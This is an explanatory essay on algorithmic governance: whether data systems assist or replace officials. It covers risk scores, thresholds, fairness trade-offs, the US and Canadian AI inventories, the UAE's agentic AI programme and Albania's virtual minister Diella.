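# Algorithmic governance and the risk of technocratic authoritarianism: whether data-driven systems assist or replace human judgement in government

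## Data as an aid to officials, or as the decision-maker

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer procedures to prepare, take or carry out the decisions of public bodies. Tax authorities use them to pick returns for audit, police forces to plan patrols, and welfare agencies to check claims. Academic writers often apply the term beyond the state. *Algorithmic governance*, a survey article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, also covers the software that manages platform workers and the filters that remove posts from social media. Government is a special case because a public body can stop a person's income or imprison them, and people cannot switch to a competitor.

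Most of the debate is about how much of the decision to leave to the computer. Suppose a cleaner whose hours change from week to week applies for help with her rent. The benefit office has to find out what she earns, who lives with her and whether she has reported both correctly. An official with only paper documents would read her form and payslips. An office with linked records can also check her claim against tax returns and the population register, and a program can compare her with thousands of earlier claimants.

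Big data refers to large, linked and often continuously updated records that organisations collect for many purposes and analyse by computer. The usual definition lists properties of the data, above all volume, velocity and variety. *Rationality and politics of algorithms* (Van der Voort, Klievink and colleagues, 2019) focuses instead on what an organisation does with the data. It combines several large internal and external data sets, mixes structured and unstructured data, takes in new data in near real time, runs advanced analysis, and uses data for purposes far removed from the original one. *The Real Privacy Problem* (Evgeny Morozov, *MIT Technology Review*, 2013) describes, for example, how the Italian government used an "income meter" to analyse receipts and spending patterns and flag people who spent more than they declared, a use of their data that few people have in mind when they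 pay at a till.

### A scale of delegation

Decision support gives an official a score, a ranking or a recommendation but does not act on it. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Many arrangements are possible between these two, and they differ most clearly in what happens when the official does nothing.

| Degree of delegation | What happens to the cleaner's claim | If the official does nothing |
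|---|---|---|
| Statistics for policy-makers | The ministry learns that people with irregular hours often misreport their income, and the minister considers a new rule. An official reads her file as before. | Her claim waits. |
| A score shown to an official | The official sees "82 out of 100" beside her file and decides what to make of it. | Her claim waits. |
| A recommended default | The screen opens with "refuse" already selected. The official confirms or changes it. | Her claim waits. |
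| Action unless an official objects | The system schedules a refusal for Friday and notifies the official. | She gets a refusal on Friday. |
| Action with no official | The system refuses the claim and sends her a letter. | No official has the file. |

The 82 is a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person or case is to have some outcome, here an incorrect claim. The recommended default also needs a threshold, the score above which the system recommends or takes an action. Once the system acts unless somebody objects, an official who does nothing consents to the action, and a busy week can lead to more refusals than a deliberate policy would. Whether a refusal then counts as an automated decision depends on whether the official opened the file, which an organisation chart will not show.

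*Algorithmic governance* reduces the scale to two types of system, recommender and fully automated, and divides each by how much outsiders can see of its workings. It calls transparent recommenders "autonomy-friendly" and opaque ones "trust-based", and transparent automated systems "licensed" and opaque ones "out-of-control". The article concedes that real systems shift between these categories. Police forces mostly use crime prediction as a recommender, for example, but officers have complained that it leaves them little discretion, the lawful freedom to weigh the facts of a case and choose among outcomes.

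Moving from aid to decision-maker is also technically easy. *The nodality disconnect of data-driven government* uses an older distinction between detectors, the tools a government uses to take in information, and effectors, the tools it uses to try to change something. The cleaner's score starts as a detector. It becomes an effector if the office connects it to the payments system, even though the data and model stay the same.

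### The case for keeping data in an advisory role

The aid view is that data systems should inform officials, who still make the decisions. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, defended this view in a 2025 piece on official statistics. It observed that governments used to speak of "evidence-informed" decisions and now speak of "data-driven" ones. The newer phrase can mean that data triggers a debate that people then settle, or that data determines the outcome once someone has set the parameters. The OECD sees the rhetoric drifting towards the second meaning.

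The OECD argues that elected leaders should make decisions that involve trade-offs, because citizens have entrusted them with those decisions. Statistics give leaders and their opponents some common facts to argue from. Removing the decision-maker also removes a step in the democratic process. "Official Statistics are produced to inform decisions, not to make them", the OECD concludes. It also warns that an automated process may handle unusual circumstances badly and out of sight. If the cleaner's sister moved in for two months after a flood, for example, the register would show a second adult with a wage, but an official could ask about her.

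Vydra and Klievink (2019) make a harder argument for the same view in *Techno-optimism and policy-pessimism in the public sector big data debate*. They discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that black defendants who did not reoffend had received higher risk scores than white defendants who did not, but the company behind the program disputed their methods. The disagreement rested on two ideas of fairness: that a given score should mean the same risk in every group, and that people who behave alike should get similar scores whatever their group.

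A hypothetical benefit office shows why giving risk marks the same meaning everywhere can conflict with equal false-positive rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims from a northern district are incorrect, as are 150 of 1,000 from a southern district. A program marks each claim high or low risk, and in both districts 60% of high-risk claims and 10% of low-risk claims turn out to be incorrect. For these figures to hold, the program must mark 400 claims high risk in the north and 100 in the south. In the north, 160 of the 700 correct claims, or 23%, are then false positives, meaning that they are wrongly marked high risk. In the south, 40 of 850 are, or about 5%. As long as some high marks are wrong, the office can equalise these rates only if a high or a low mark means different things in the two districts. If it cut the high marks in the north to about 80, more than a quarter of the low-risk claims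 there would be incorrect, against 10% in the south. The conflict would disappear if the program predicted perfectly or if both districts had the same share of incorrect claims, but both conditions are rare in practice.

Somebody therefore has to choose between the two kinds of fairness, and on the aid view that person should answer to voters. But the example is also a problem for the aid view, because the choice is already built into the score. An official who sees only "82 out of 100" does not regain that choice by making the final decision.

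### The case for letting the system decide

According to the replacement view, data systems can and should make some or most public decisions themselves. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books and a technology investor, made an influential case for this view in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in *Beyond Transparency* (2013), a collection from the civic-technology group Code for America. O'Reilly starts from regulation in the engineer's sense, as when a car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air or a mail filter regulates spam. He argues that such systems combine a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, algorithms that adjust to new data, and a periodic check on whether the algorithms are right.

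O'Reilly complains that government mostly writes rules and seldom finds out whether they work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had begun to flag hedge funds whose returns exceeded those of funds with the same stated methods, but every flag led to a long investigation of a single case, whereas Google changes the rules for everyone when it finds a new kind of spam. O'Reilly wants legislatures to set goals, rights and limits in durable laws, and agencies to treat detailed regulations as always open to revision, as programmers treat code. He calls officials acting on data by hand "an essential first step", and says that once an agency knows its interventions work, it should begin to automate them. Thirteen years later, the United Arab Emirates' government is backing the idea through its programme for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out sequences of actions by themselves.

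The cleaner might well prefer an automated decision. She gets an answer in seconds, before her rent is overdue. Another claimant with the same facts gets the same answer, whichever office handles the claim, and no official can favour a relative. If the program rejects too many honest people with irregular hours, the error affects claimants across the whole country, but engineers can also correct it everywhere at once. Retraining several thousand officials takes far longer and works less well. In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, James Hughes (2018) points out that laws and bureaucracies already exist partly to remove idiosyncrasy and bias, so automation continues their work more cheaply. He cites a finding that automated selection was 50% more accurate than people at picking the best job candidates. But he concedes that sentencing algorithms have done little to reduce racial bias, because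 they draw on the records of a racist society.

O'Reilly acknowledges that his approach has risks, chiefly "mission creep". For example, other American agencies had asked the National Security Agency for data it had gathered to fight foreign terrorism, so that they could use it against domestic crime and even copyright infringement. To address this, he proposes strict limits on reuse, data that outsiders can audit, and regular tests against the law's original purpose.

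### Who sets the goal

In *The Meme Hustler* (2013), Morozov objects to the "desired outcome" in algorithmic regulation. O'Reilly calls the central bank probably the best existing example of such regulation, and Morozov replies that it is the only political institution that fits. A central bank has a numerical target and a few instruments. Elsewhere, people disagree about what the target should be and settle the disagreement through politics.

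Morozov dwells on a story O'Reilly told about the congressional leader Nancy Pelosi. She had said that a copyright bill must satisfy both the technology industry and the film industry. O'Reilly thought she should instead get the right answer, as Google does when it demotes worthless websites. Morozov observes that Congress owes something to an industry with a grievance, even when its bill is bad, whereas Google owes nothing to the websites in its index. Under algorithmic regulation, citizens may report bugs in the system but are not invited to ask whether its goals are right. In 2014 Tim McCormick put a similar point to O'Reilly, asking whether a deep understanding of the desired outcome is possible for "wicked problems", on which people hold competing values.

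A benefit office's choice of what to measure can determine which errors it tries to reduce, without anyone noticing. The office can count payments to people who were not entitled to them, but it has much more trouble counting entitled people who gave up, since they leave few records. If engineers tune a program to reduce wrongful payments, its measured performance will improve year after year while eligible people go without benefits.

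O'Reilly's answer is that the legislature states the goals first. That seems good enough for a speed limit or an inflation target. But welfare law usually aims to relieve hardship, deter fraud and save money, with no rule for trading one aim off against another. Whoever sets the threshold has to invent that rule and, if the system is continuously adjusted, may change it every month without a vote. Morozov defends slow, complete specifications because they allow people to air their grievances before a policy takes effect.

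His broader criticism is that data-powered administration would remove bargaining and deliberation from politics entirely. This criticism applies more to O'Reilly's talks, in which he hoped to "fix things without politics", than to the chapter, which leaves goals and rights to legislation. The narrower point about thresholds holds whether or not the broader criticism is right.

### From enlightened monarchs to algocracy

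The hope of governing by technical reason is much older than the computer. Hughes traces it from eighteenth-century monarchs such as Frederick II of Prussia and Catherine the Great, who presented the state as an instrument of science, to the American Progressives, who built federal agencies to combat waste and cronyism. In the twentieth century, a movement called "technocracy" proposed that scientists and engineers run the government and the economy.

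Cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, offered a technical method for governing by data. Soviet ideologues first rejected it as a reactionary American import, but by the 1960s they had made it the official doctrine of economic planning. In Chile, Salvador Allende's short-lived government set up a computer hub to coordinate the economy, with advice from the British cybernetician Stafford Beer. The RAND Corporation pitched a cybernetic style of management to American cities in the late 1960s, but according to Morozov its models never handled the messiness of urban life. The Soviet effort failed because some of the cybernetics institutes never got a computer, the information for a single plan took years to collect, and enterprises sent in figures that everyone knew to be useless. Computers are now cheap and widely available, but the people who supply the data are still tempted to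 falsify it.

In a 2014 *New Yorker* essay, excerpted by the P2P Foundation, Morozov wrote that O'Reilly's scheme is a long way from Beer's socialist utopia but relies on the same cybernetic principle.

The word "algocracy" came from the study of work. The German sociologist Max Weber thought a fully developed bureaucracy "practically indestructible", a claim that the sociologist A. Aneesh challenged in *Technologically Coded Authority*. In *Global Labor* (2009), Aneesh studied people in India who worked online for corporations in the United States without a bureaucracy directly supervising them. Aneesh found that software organised their work, and distinguished this rule by code from both bureaucracy and the market. Algocracy has since come to mean a system of rule in which algorithms structure or take the decisions and limit human participation. The philosopher John Danaher developed the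 "threat of algocracy" from Morozov's worries. In a bureaucracy, a sympathetic official may accept a cleaner's form without the landlord's tax number even if the rules say to reject it, but an online form that will not advance past the empty box does not allow that exception.

### The promise and the practice

Public administration scholars doubted whether better data lead to better decisions. Van der Voort and colleagues distinguished four possible effects of big data. Analysts might supply better information, and decision-makers might take in more of it. Analysts might also pursue their own interests under cover of supplying information, and decision-makers might choose whatever information suits them. The researchers looked at two cities and found signs of all four effects.

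The Dutch city of Tilburg combined its own records with police data on burglary, robbery and theft in a dashboard. Users could click on a neighbourhood and see incidents, methods, the value of stolen goods and the postcodes of the "top 100" offenders. One respondent said that the city had previously used "a scattergun approach" and now aimed at specific targets. The mayor, the police chief and the district attorney still made the decisions, and staff checked the patterns by consulting experts and visiting neighbourhoods. But the same respondent described turning on the dashboard and telling the mayor where "we need to push" to "score on street robberies". The mayor sometimes set the dashboard aside because residents felt unsafe in ways that crime counts did not capture.

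The Milan project was more openly political. Before a mayoral election, a civic association asked analysts how international Milan was, and they gathered census, telephone and social media data. When the project leader saw the first charts, he said, "the data don't tell me anything". The project recovered after designers turned the data into maps. The leader then dropped comparisons in which Milan looked less international than other cities, and insisted on weekly and monthly figures although the analysts could have provided much more frequent ones. The analysts also had power, because they devised categories and methods of combining data that shaped the results in ways the leader could not control.

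Van der Voort and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is thin, and they present the two cases as a way of learning, not as proof. One of the researchers took part in the Milan project as a mediator, and the Tilburg account relies on two interviewees and an analyst's e-mails. Both cities used data in the mildest way, to give policy-makers statistics rather than to decide individual claims. The result is therefore more telling for the view of data as an aid, since even in these cases analysts and politicians were making choices before the formal decision.

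Vydra and Klievink examine the optimists' case more generally by contrasting an extreme "techno-optimism" with an equally extreme "policy-pessimism", both constructed for argument and not presented as anybody's actual position. Optimists expect better data to lead to better decisions. But policy-makers need a long run of past figures to know what a sudden jump means, and the Bank of England declined to use one big data source because its history was too short. Optimists also promise speed, which is of little use when the effects of a school reform take years to appear.

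A useful distinction is between predicting an outcome and knowing its cause. A government that wants to evacuate a coast before a storm already knows that evacuation saves lives, so it mainly needs an accurate forecast. A government that wants to reduce poverty needs to know what causes it, which a forecast of who will be poor does not show. In a benefit office, a model may predict very well that people with irregular hours will misreport their income, without showing whether they are cheating or whether the form asks for a monthly figure they do not have. Officials would have reason to investigate in the first case, but in the second they would need to change the form.

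### Technocracy without authoritarianism, and the reverse

Critics sometimes warn that data-driven government could lead to technocratic authoritarianism, a term that combines two things that can exist separately. Technocracy is rule justified by expertise or technical results rather than popular consent. Authoritarian practices are acts that weaken accountability, pluralism or dissent in any kind of state. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

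A central bank in a democracy is technocratic because unelected economists set interest rates and justify their decisions by results. It need not be authoritarian, since it publishes its data and the legislature can rewrite its mandate. A ruler who jails critics and steers benefits to loyal villages is authoritarian but may not rely on experts at all. Good digital services are little evidence either way. Morozov writes that Singapore lets people file paperwork in minutes but does little to give them a say in policy.

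Technocracy and authoritarianism combine when a government treats its results as a reason not to answer questions. Suppose an office refuses a cleaner's claim and she asks why. In *The Real Privacy Problem*, Morozov quotes the legal scholar Tal Zarsky as saying that when a system weighs thousands of variables, the most a government could say is that the algorithm found this on the basis of earlier cases. The office is technocratic, but a tribunal may still be able to order it to reopen her file. The government becomes authoritarian as well if it abolishes that appeal and stops publishing error rates because the program is "accurate".

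Whether data assists officials or replaces them does not determine whether a government becomes authoritarian. Hughes wants far more automation than most people would accept, but he also insists on transparency and democratic oversight of the algorithms, with automated tools to help citizens exercise that oversight. A ministry could require an official to sign every refusal and still use the linked records to identify claimants who had signed a petition against it.

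## How far governments now delegate decisions

Most of the AI systems that governments disclose read, search, summarise and sort information for their own staff. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have made the boldest official promises of systems that decide by themselves. The United States and Canada make smaller claims, but they publish lists of their systems.

### The American inventory

On 14 April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, published an inventory of the government's AI uses in 2025. It lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, including some that are only planned and some that agencies have already retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818, about half, as deployed or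 piloted.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. About 9% of all entries had been retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That leaves roughly a third in regular use.

The growth figures also need careful interpretation. Government Executive reports a 105% rise in a year and Brookings a 69% rise, because they start from different totals for 2024 (1,757 and about 2,130). Part of the rise comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research projects and had not greatly changed what it does.

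Common uses include finding and summarising text, spotting patterns in data, predictive modelling and chatbots. Versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant account for 102 entries. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. But some entries are much closer to the state's coercive powers. Brookings counted 170 uses that support law enforcement at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security, as well as 17 at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits processing. The health department's family agency uses two tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

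### What "high-impact" means

Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. The label covers both a program whose score an official nearly always adopts and one that sends the decision letter itself, so 445 is not the number of systems that take decisions.

The label therefore does not show how many of the 445 support an official and how many act alone, and the published analyses do not attempt a count. The titles offer only hints. "Summarization of Clinical Data" sounds like help for a doctor, while "Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement" seems to act by itself, though presumably against devices on a computer network. Agencies are supposed to describe testing, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses, which would help, but Brookings found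 that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

The test also gives agencies a reason to describe a system as an aid. Agencies first presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not, often because the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Immigration and Customs Enforcement took such uses out of the high-impact category, but Customs and Border Protection, which is in the same department, kept them in while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action.

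Under the Biden administration the test had been whether a system would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched about 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 175 of the uses flagged under the old test, or 85%, kept an equivalent label. But 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the downgraded uses helps FBI field offices triage threats. Its ranking is presumably not the principal basis for an arrest, but it can still determine which warnings agents read first and which they read too late.

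Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether a system is part of a decision process than whether it is the principal basis for the decision. A rule covering any system that is part of the process would apply to many more systems, probably including a good number of harmless ones, but it would at least stop an agency from avoiding scrutiny by pointing to a person at the end of the process.

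The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, as are national security uses in other agencies and most basic research. The inventory also omits any AI used inside agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Donald Trump created in 2025. Agencies report their own uses, and some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI while others did not.

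### Canada's register

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 of its more than 200 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed how every entry described the data, the procedures around the system and the part left to human judgement. The study did not test the systems or observe officials using them.

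As in the United States, most of the systems, about 86%, are for government employees. About 39% are in production and 44% in development. A tool that only staff can see may still affect the public. The border agency uses one to score the risk of low-value courier packages, and the employment department uses a model to pick out unemployment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If staff then leave those cases alone, the model has in effect closed them, and a claimant whose case it misjudged may get no human review.

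Das and colleagues found the register fairly informative about technical capabilities, developers and expected time savings. It has much less on how officials are meant to use the output. For example, the border agency's name-matching tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed, and ranks matches to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so it is unclear whether they are free to ignore a flag or must pull the traveller aside.

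The entries also contain little about training, even for tools used in medical assessments and security screening. Entries for pilots often describe the results as provisional, but many entries for established systems emphasize accuracy or efficiency, or leave out the possibility of error. Some entries specify who decides. The entry for a security screening tool states that officers make the final decision, but that statement doesn't show how often officers disagree with the tool.

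The best-known omission is Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visas and study and work permits. Critics had raised concerns about it for years. No system of that name is on the register, though Das and colleagues allow that it may be listed under another name. In that case, applicants who had read about Chinook would have difficulty looking it up.

They conclude that registers shape what counts as AI and who has to answer for it, and so can offer "visibility without contestability". This broad conclusion rests on the wording of the entries, which cannot establish how much freedom officers have in practice. An officer may have plenty of discretion that nobody wrote down. It is more certain that someone refused a permit cannot learn from the register whether to challenge an officer's judgement or a computer's ranking.

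### The Emirates' plan for agentic government

The clearest official statement of the view that AI replaces human judgement in government came from the United Arab Emirates in April 2026. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* also quotes him as saying that AI models can now run a series of actions "without human intervention". In a post on X, carried by Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026), he wrote that AI "is no longer a tool" and that it now "analyses, decides, executes".

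Officials carrying out the plan have described it more cautiously. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's committee, said that agentic AI "does not replace people, it makes them more capable", according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making* reports that the main guiding principle at a workshop for more than 100 officials was that "humans lead and Agentic AI enables". Even the April announcement called AI a partner that would "support decisions".

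Both statements could be true of the same system, although they sound opposed. An agent might fetch a person's records, check them and draft a reply without human intervention, then stop for an official to decide and sign. Or a minister might set the rules for residence permits and let an agent grant or refuse every application. Humans would still lead in the sense that a person chose the policy, but no official would have judged any applicant's case. The slogan would have a definite meaning only if the government specified which decisions need a person and what that person has to examine.

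The systems launched so far are closer to the cautious version. At a national retreat in 2026, the government introduced its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes most of them as helping staff: the procurement agent "supports procurement teams", for example, and the customer service agent gives employees information faster. The Cabinet later adopted 32 AI advisors that assess the likely effects of proposals and make recommendations to ministers. At the same meeting, covered in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, it approved an AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions, which could mean anything from formatting a text to drafting its substance.

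Much of the programme was still preparation in the autumn. The first phase had gone into building skills, surveying government services and setting priorities, and the projects that ministries had submitted were to start in the next phase (Aletihad, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase*, 2026). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform of AI models and tools for federal bodies (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). An AI assistant for the public, called Mira, is due in March 2027.

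The targets are better evidence of the pressure on officials than of the powers of the machines. Half of all "sectors, services and operations" is hard to measure, because a ministry could meet the target by automating leave requests and invoices or by automating permits and fines. Ministers have a strong reason to report success either way, since the prime minister said he would assess them on how fast they adopt the technology. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says that teams headed by those ministers will set the targets and the indicators for evaluating the change.

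One part of the programme aims to make complex decision-making ten times faster, according to Aletihad (2026). Suppose a decision now takes 50 working days, and officials spend 10 of them reading the evidence and arguing about it. At ten times the speed, it would take five days. Even if the agents did everything else instantly, the officials would have half the time they have now. To meet such a target, people would have to deliberate less or leave some decisions to the system.

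### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further than the Emirates in the title it gave to software. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a software assistant, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Rama promised that the ministries would gradually hand decisions on public tenders to Diella, and that this would rid the tenders of corruption.

Diella has much weaker legal standing than the title of minister suggests. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who are eligible to sit in parliament, which rules out software. The president's decree on the new government therefore made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. If Diella rejected a bid unfairly, Rama would formally be accountable.

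Before its appointment as minister, Diella was an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it had helped people obtain documents since early 2025. As minister, it delivered a video address to parliament, and in October 2025 Rama announced 83 more assistants to follow debates for the Socialist members, but none of these tasks involves awarding contracts.

The promise about tenders also depends on work done before the award. Officials can write a specification that only one company meets. A program that compares prices and checks certificates doesn't take bribes, but it would still choose that company if it applied the specification correctly. Judging how much power has moved to Diella requires knowing who writes the specifications, who sets the weights for price and quality, and whether an official can overturn the result.

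### What a list of systems can show

Inventories show that a system exists, who supplied it and whether it is still a trial. They also expose inconsistencies, such as two American immigration agencies labelling similar uses differently. The supplier matters because an official may have to ask a company how the program works. Contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed American systems whose origin is known. It is harder to follow a system from year to year because some agencies do not give their entries a permanent number.

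However, counting entries is a poor way to measure delegation because it ignores how many decisions each system makes. Suppose a benefit office lists 20 systems, of which 19 help staff draft letters and one decides 400,000 claims a year. An analyst could report that 95% of the office's systems support its staff.

The description of a single system can mislead in the same way. The entry "ranks housing claims to help caseworkers prioritise" would be accurate in an office where caseworkers read every file, in one where they approve the suggested result after half a minute, and in one where claims at the bottom of the ranking lapse before anybody opens them. An applicant's chance of having her claim properly considered would be very different in each. Telling the offices apart requires records of how long officials had each file open, how often they departed from the recommendation, and what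 happened to the claims they never reached.

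## From records to a score to an action

The designers of a program that ranks housing claims for caseworkers choose the records, choose an outcome to predict, fit a model to past cases, set a threshold score and decide what action it triggers. Each choice settles something that a caseworker would otherwise have judged claim by claim. Automation takes some judgement away from caseworkers and gives much of it to designers, who decide once for all claimants, usually before any of them has applied.

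### What the program uses and what it predicts

A benefit office could give a program the cleaner's earnings, her earlier claims, the number of addresses she has had and the language she speaks at home. All of these might help predict errors in her claim, but somebody has to judge which the office may fairly hold against her. Rotterdam gave up a welfare fraud score in 2023 after journalists exposed its racial and gender biases, which fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have found these biases beforehand by examining the categories it fed into the score and their history in Dutch welfare. This is easier to say in hindsight, but reading a list of inputs takes little effort.

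Adding more records does not always improve a score much. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) used a 2% sample of Germany's labour market records to simulate a system that identifies jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Most of the improvement in the score came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency, so an agency could leave out much of the other personal data and lose little.

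Designers also have to choose what the score predicts. The office wants to know whether the cleaner is cheating, but no database records this directly. It has to use a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for what it wants to predict, such as an investigator's finding that a claim was incorrect. That finding covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Child-protection scores have the same problem, since agencies record a child's removal from home more reliably than harm.

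A convenient proxy can disadvantage a whole group. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. Poorer people who live far from the city centre arrive late more often because of traffic and poor public transport, so they would score badly even if they did better work. Proxies can also preserve old prejudice. In the 1980s a British medical school based a program for sorting applications on its own earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had.

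### Fitting the model to past cases

To fit a model, a program goes through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the weight of each characteristic until the scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. Designers decide which past cases to use, what counts as a close match and whether anyone must be able to follow the calculation. In enforcement, the choice of cases causes the most trouble, because an office knows the outcome only for claimants it suspected enough to investigate.

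Suppose claimants in each of two districts make errors in 5% of claims. One year the office checks 800 claims in the north and 200 in the south, and finds 40 errors and 10 errors. If the program shares out the next year's checks according to the number of errors found, it will send 80% of them north again, and the office will go on finding four times as many errors there. Dividing errors by checks would show that the two districts have the same error rate, unless investigators searched northern files more thoroughly. In that case, the office would need some random checks, done the same way everywhere.

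Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the same problem in policing, where extra patrols in an immigrant neighbourhood lead police to record more crime there, which then seems to justify the patrols. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in the Dutch tax authority's childcare benefit system, in which a model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. According to Amnesty, the model kept adapting to experience without meaningful human oversight.

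### The threshold and the action

A score has no effect until someone decides how high is high enough. Suppose the model gives the cleaner's claim a probability *p* of being incorrect. Let *A* be the cost of acting wrongly against an honest claimant, and *B* the cost of missing an incorrect claim, with hardship and lost trust counted along with money. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. If the office acts, it makes a mistake only when the claim is correct, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it leaves the claim alone, its expected cost is *pB*. Acting is better when

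(1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*, which rearranges to *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the errors are equally bad, the office should act when the probability of wrongdoing is above 50%. If wrongful action is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold rises to 80%, and if a missed case is four times as bad, it falls to 20%. At a 20% threshold, four out of five people just above it have done nothing wrong.

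Data can help to estimate *p*, and perhaps the money lost on an incorrect claim. But data cannot determine how many honest people the state may trouble to catch one dishonest person, because that is a political choice. Few offices write down *A* and *B*, but a councillor can work out their ratio from the threshold, since using a threshold of *t* means counting a wrongful action as *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed case.

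The right threshold also depends on the action. If the office phones the cleaner by mistake, she loses ten minutes, but if it wrongly stops her payments, she could lose her flat. An office that begins with phone calls and later connects the score to the payments system should therefore raise the threshold. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out debt notices based on a computer's calculation.

In practice the budget often sets the threshold. An office with enough staff for 2,000 investigations investigates the 2,000 highest scores, which is how Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues model the problem. If the office then hires more investigators, people who were not suspects the month before become suspects, although nothing in their claims has changed. The office now acts as if wrongful investigations mattered less, though nobody decided that they do.

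### When fraud is rare

Even a fairly good fraud-detection program will flag more honest people than dishonest ones if fraud is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a program flags 80% of the dishonest claimants and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 800 dishonest claimants and 4,950 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
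| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, or about 14%, are correct. The office could truthfully advertise that the program catches 80% of fraud and gets 95% of cases right, though a program that flagged nobody would get 99% right. An official who took the 80% or the 95% as the chance that a flagged person is guilty would greatly overestimate it.

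If the office takes the same action against everyone flagged, it wrongly acts against 4,950 people to avoid missing 800 cases. That is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful action, which might be true if the action is a short letter but is much less plausible if it is a suspended benefit. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of fraudsters in the population. If 10% of claimants were fraudulent, the same program would produce 8,000 true flags and 4,500 false ones, so 64% of its flags would be right. A model can therefore work well on people whom caseworkers already suspect but badly on claimants in general.

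### Ranking people for scarce help

Offices use scores to decide whom to help as well as whom to suspect, and in decisions about help the choice of goal can matter more than the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that gives cash to the poor. The programme splits its budget between questionnaires to find out who is poor, which cost about $13 a household, and transfers of $100. They treated a programme that surveys 20% of households and pays 5% as typical. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, that programme already divides its money well. If the goal gives extra weight to the very poorest, it should spend more on questionnaires and pay fewer households. Both goals could be described as helping the poor, so a minister might not notice that they require different programmes.

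In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) study the effects of ranking itself. Under a strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the first category before anyone in the second, and people far enough down get nothing. Moon and Guha applied a strict ranking to the shelter population of a large North American city, placing families ahead of single adults. With housing for only 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get a place, because refugees were more often in families. The gap is about one percentage point to a planner, but to someone waiting in the shelter it means that refugees have a 26% better chance. When Moon and Guha instead gave families 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the relative gap fell to 13%.

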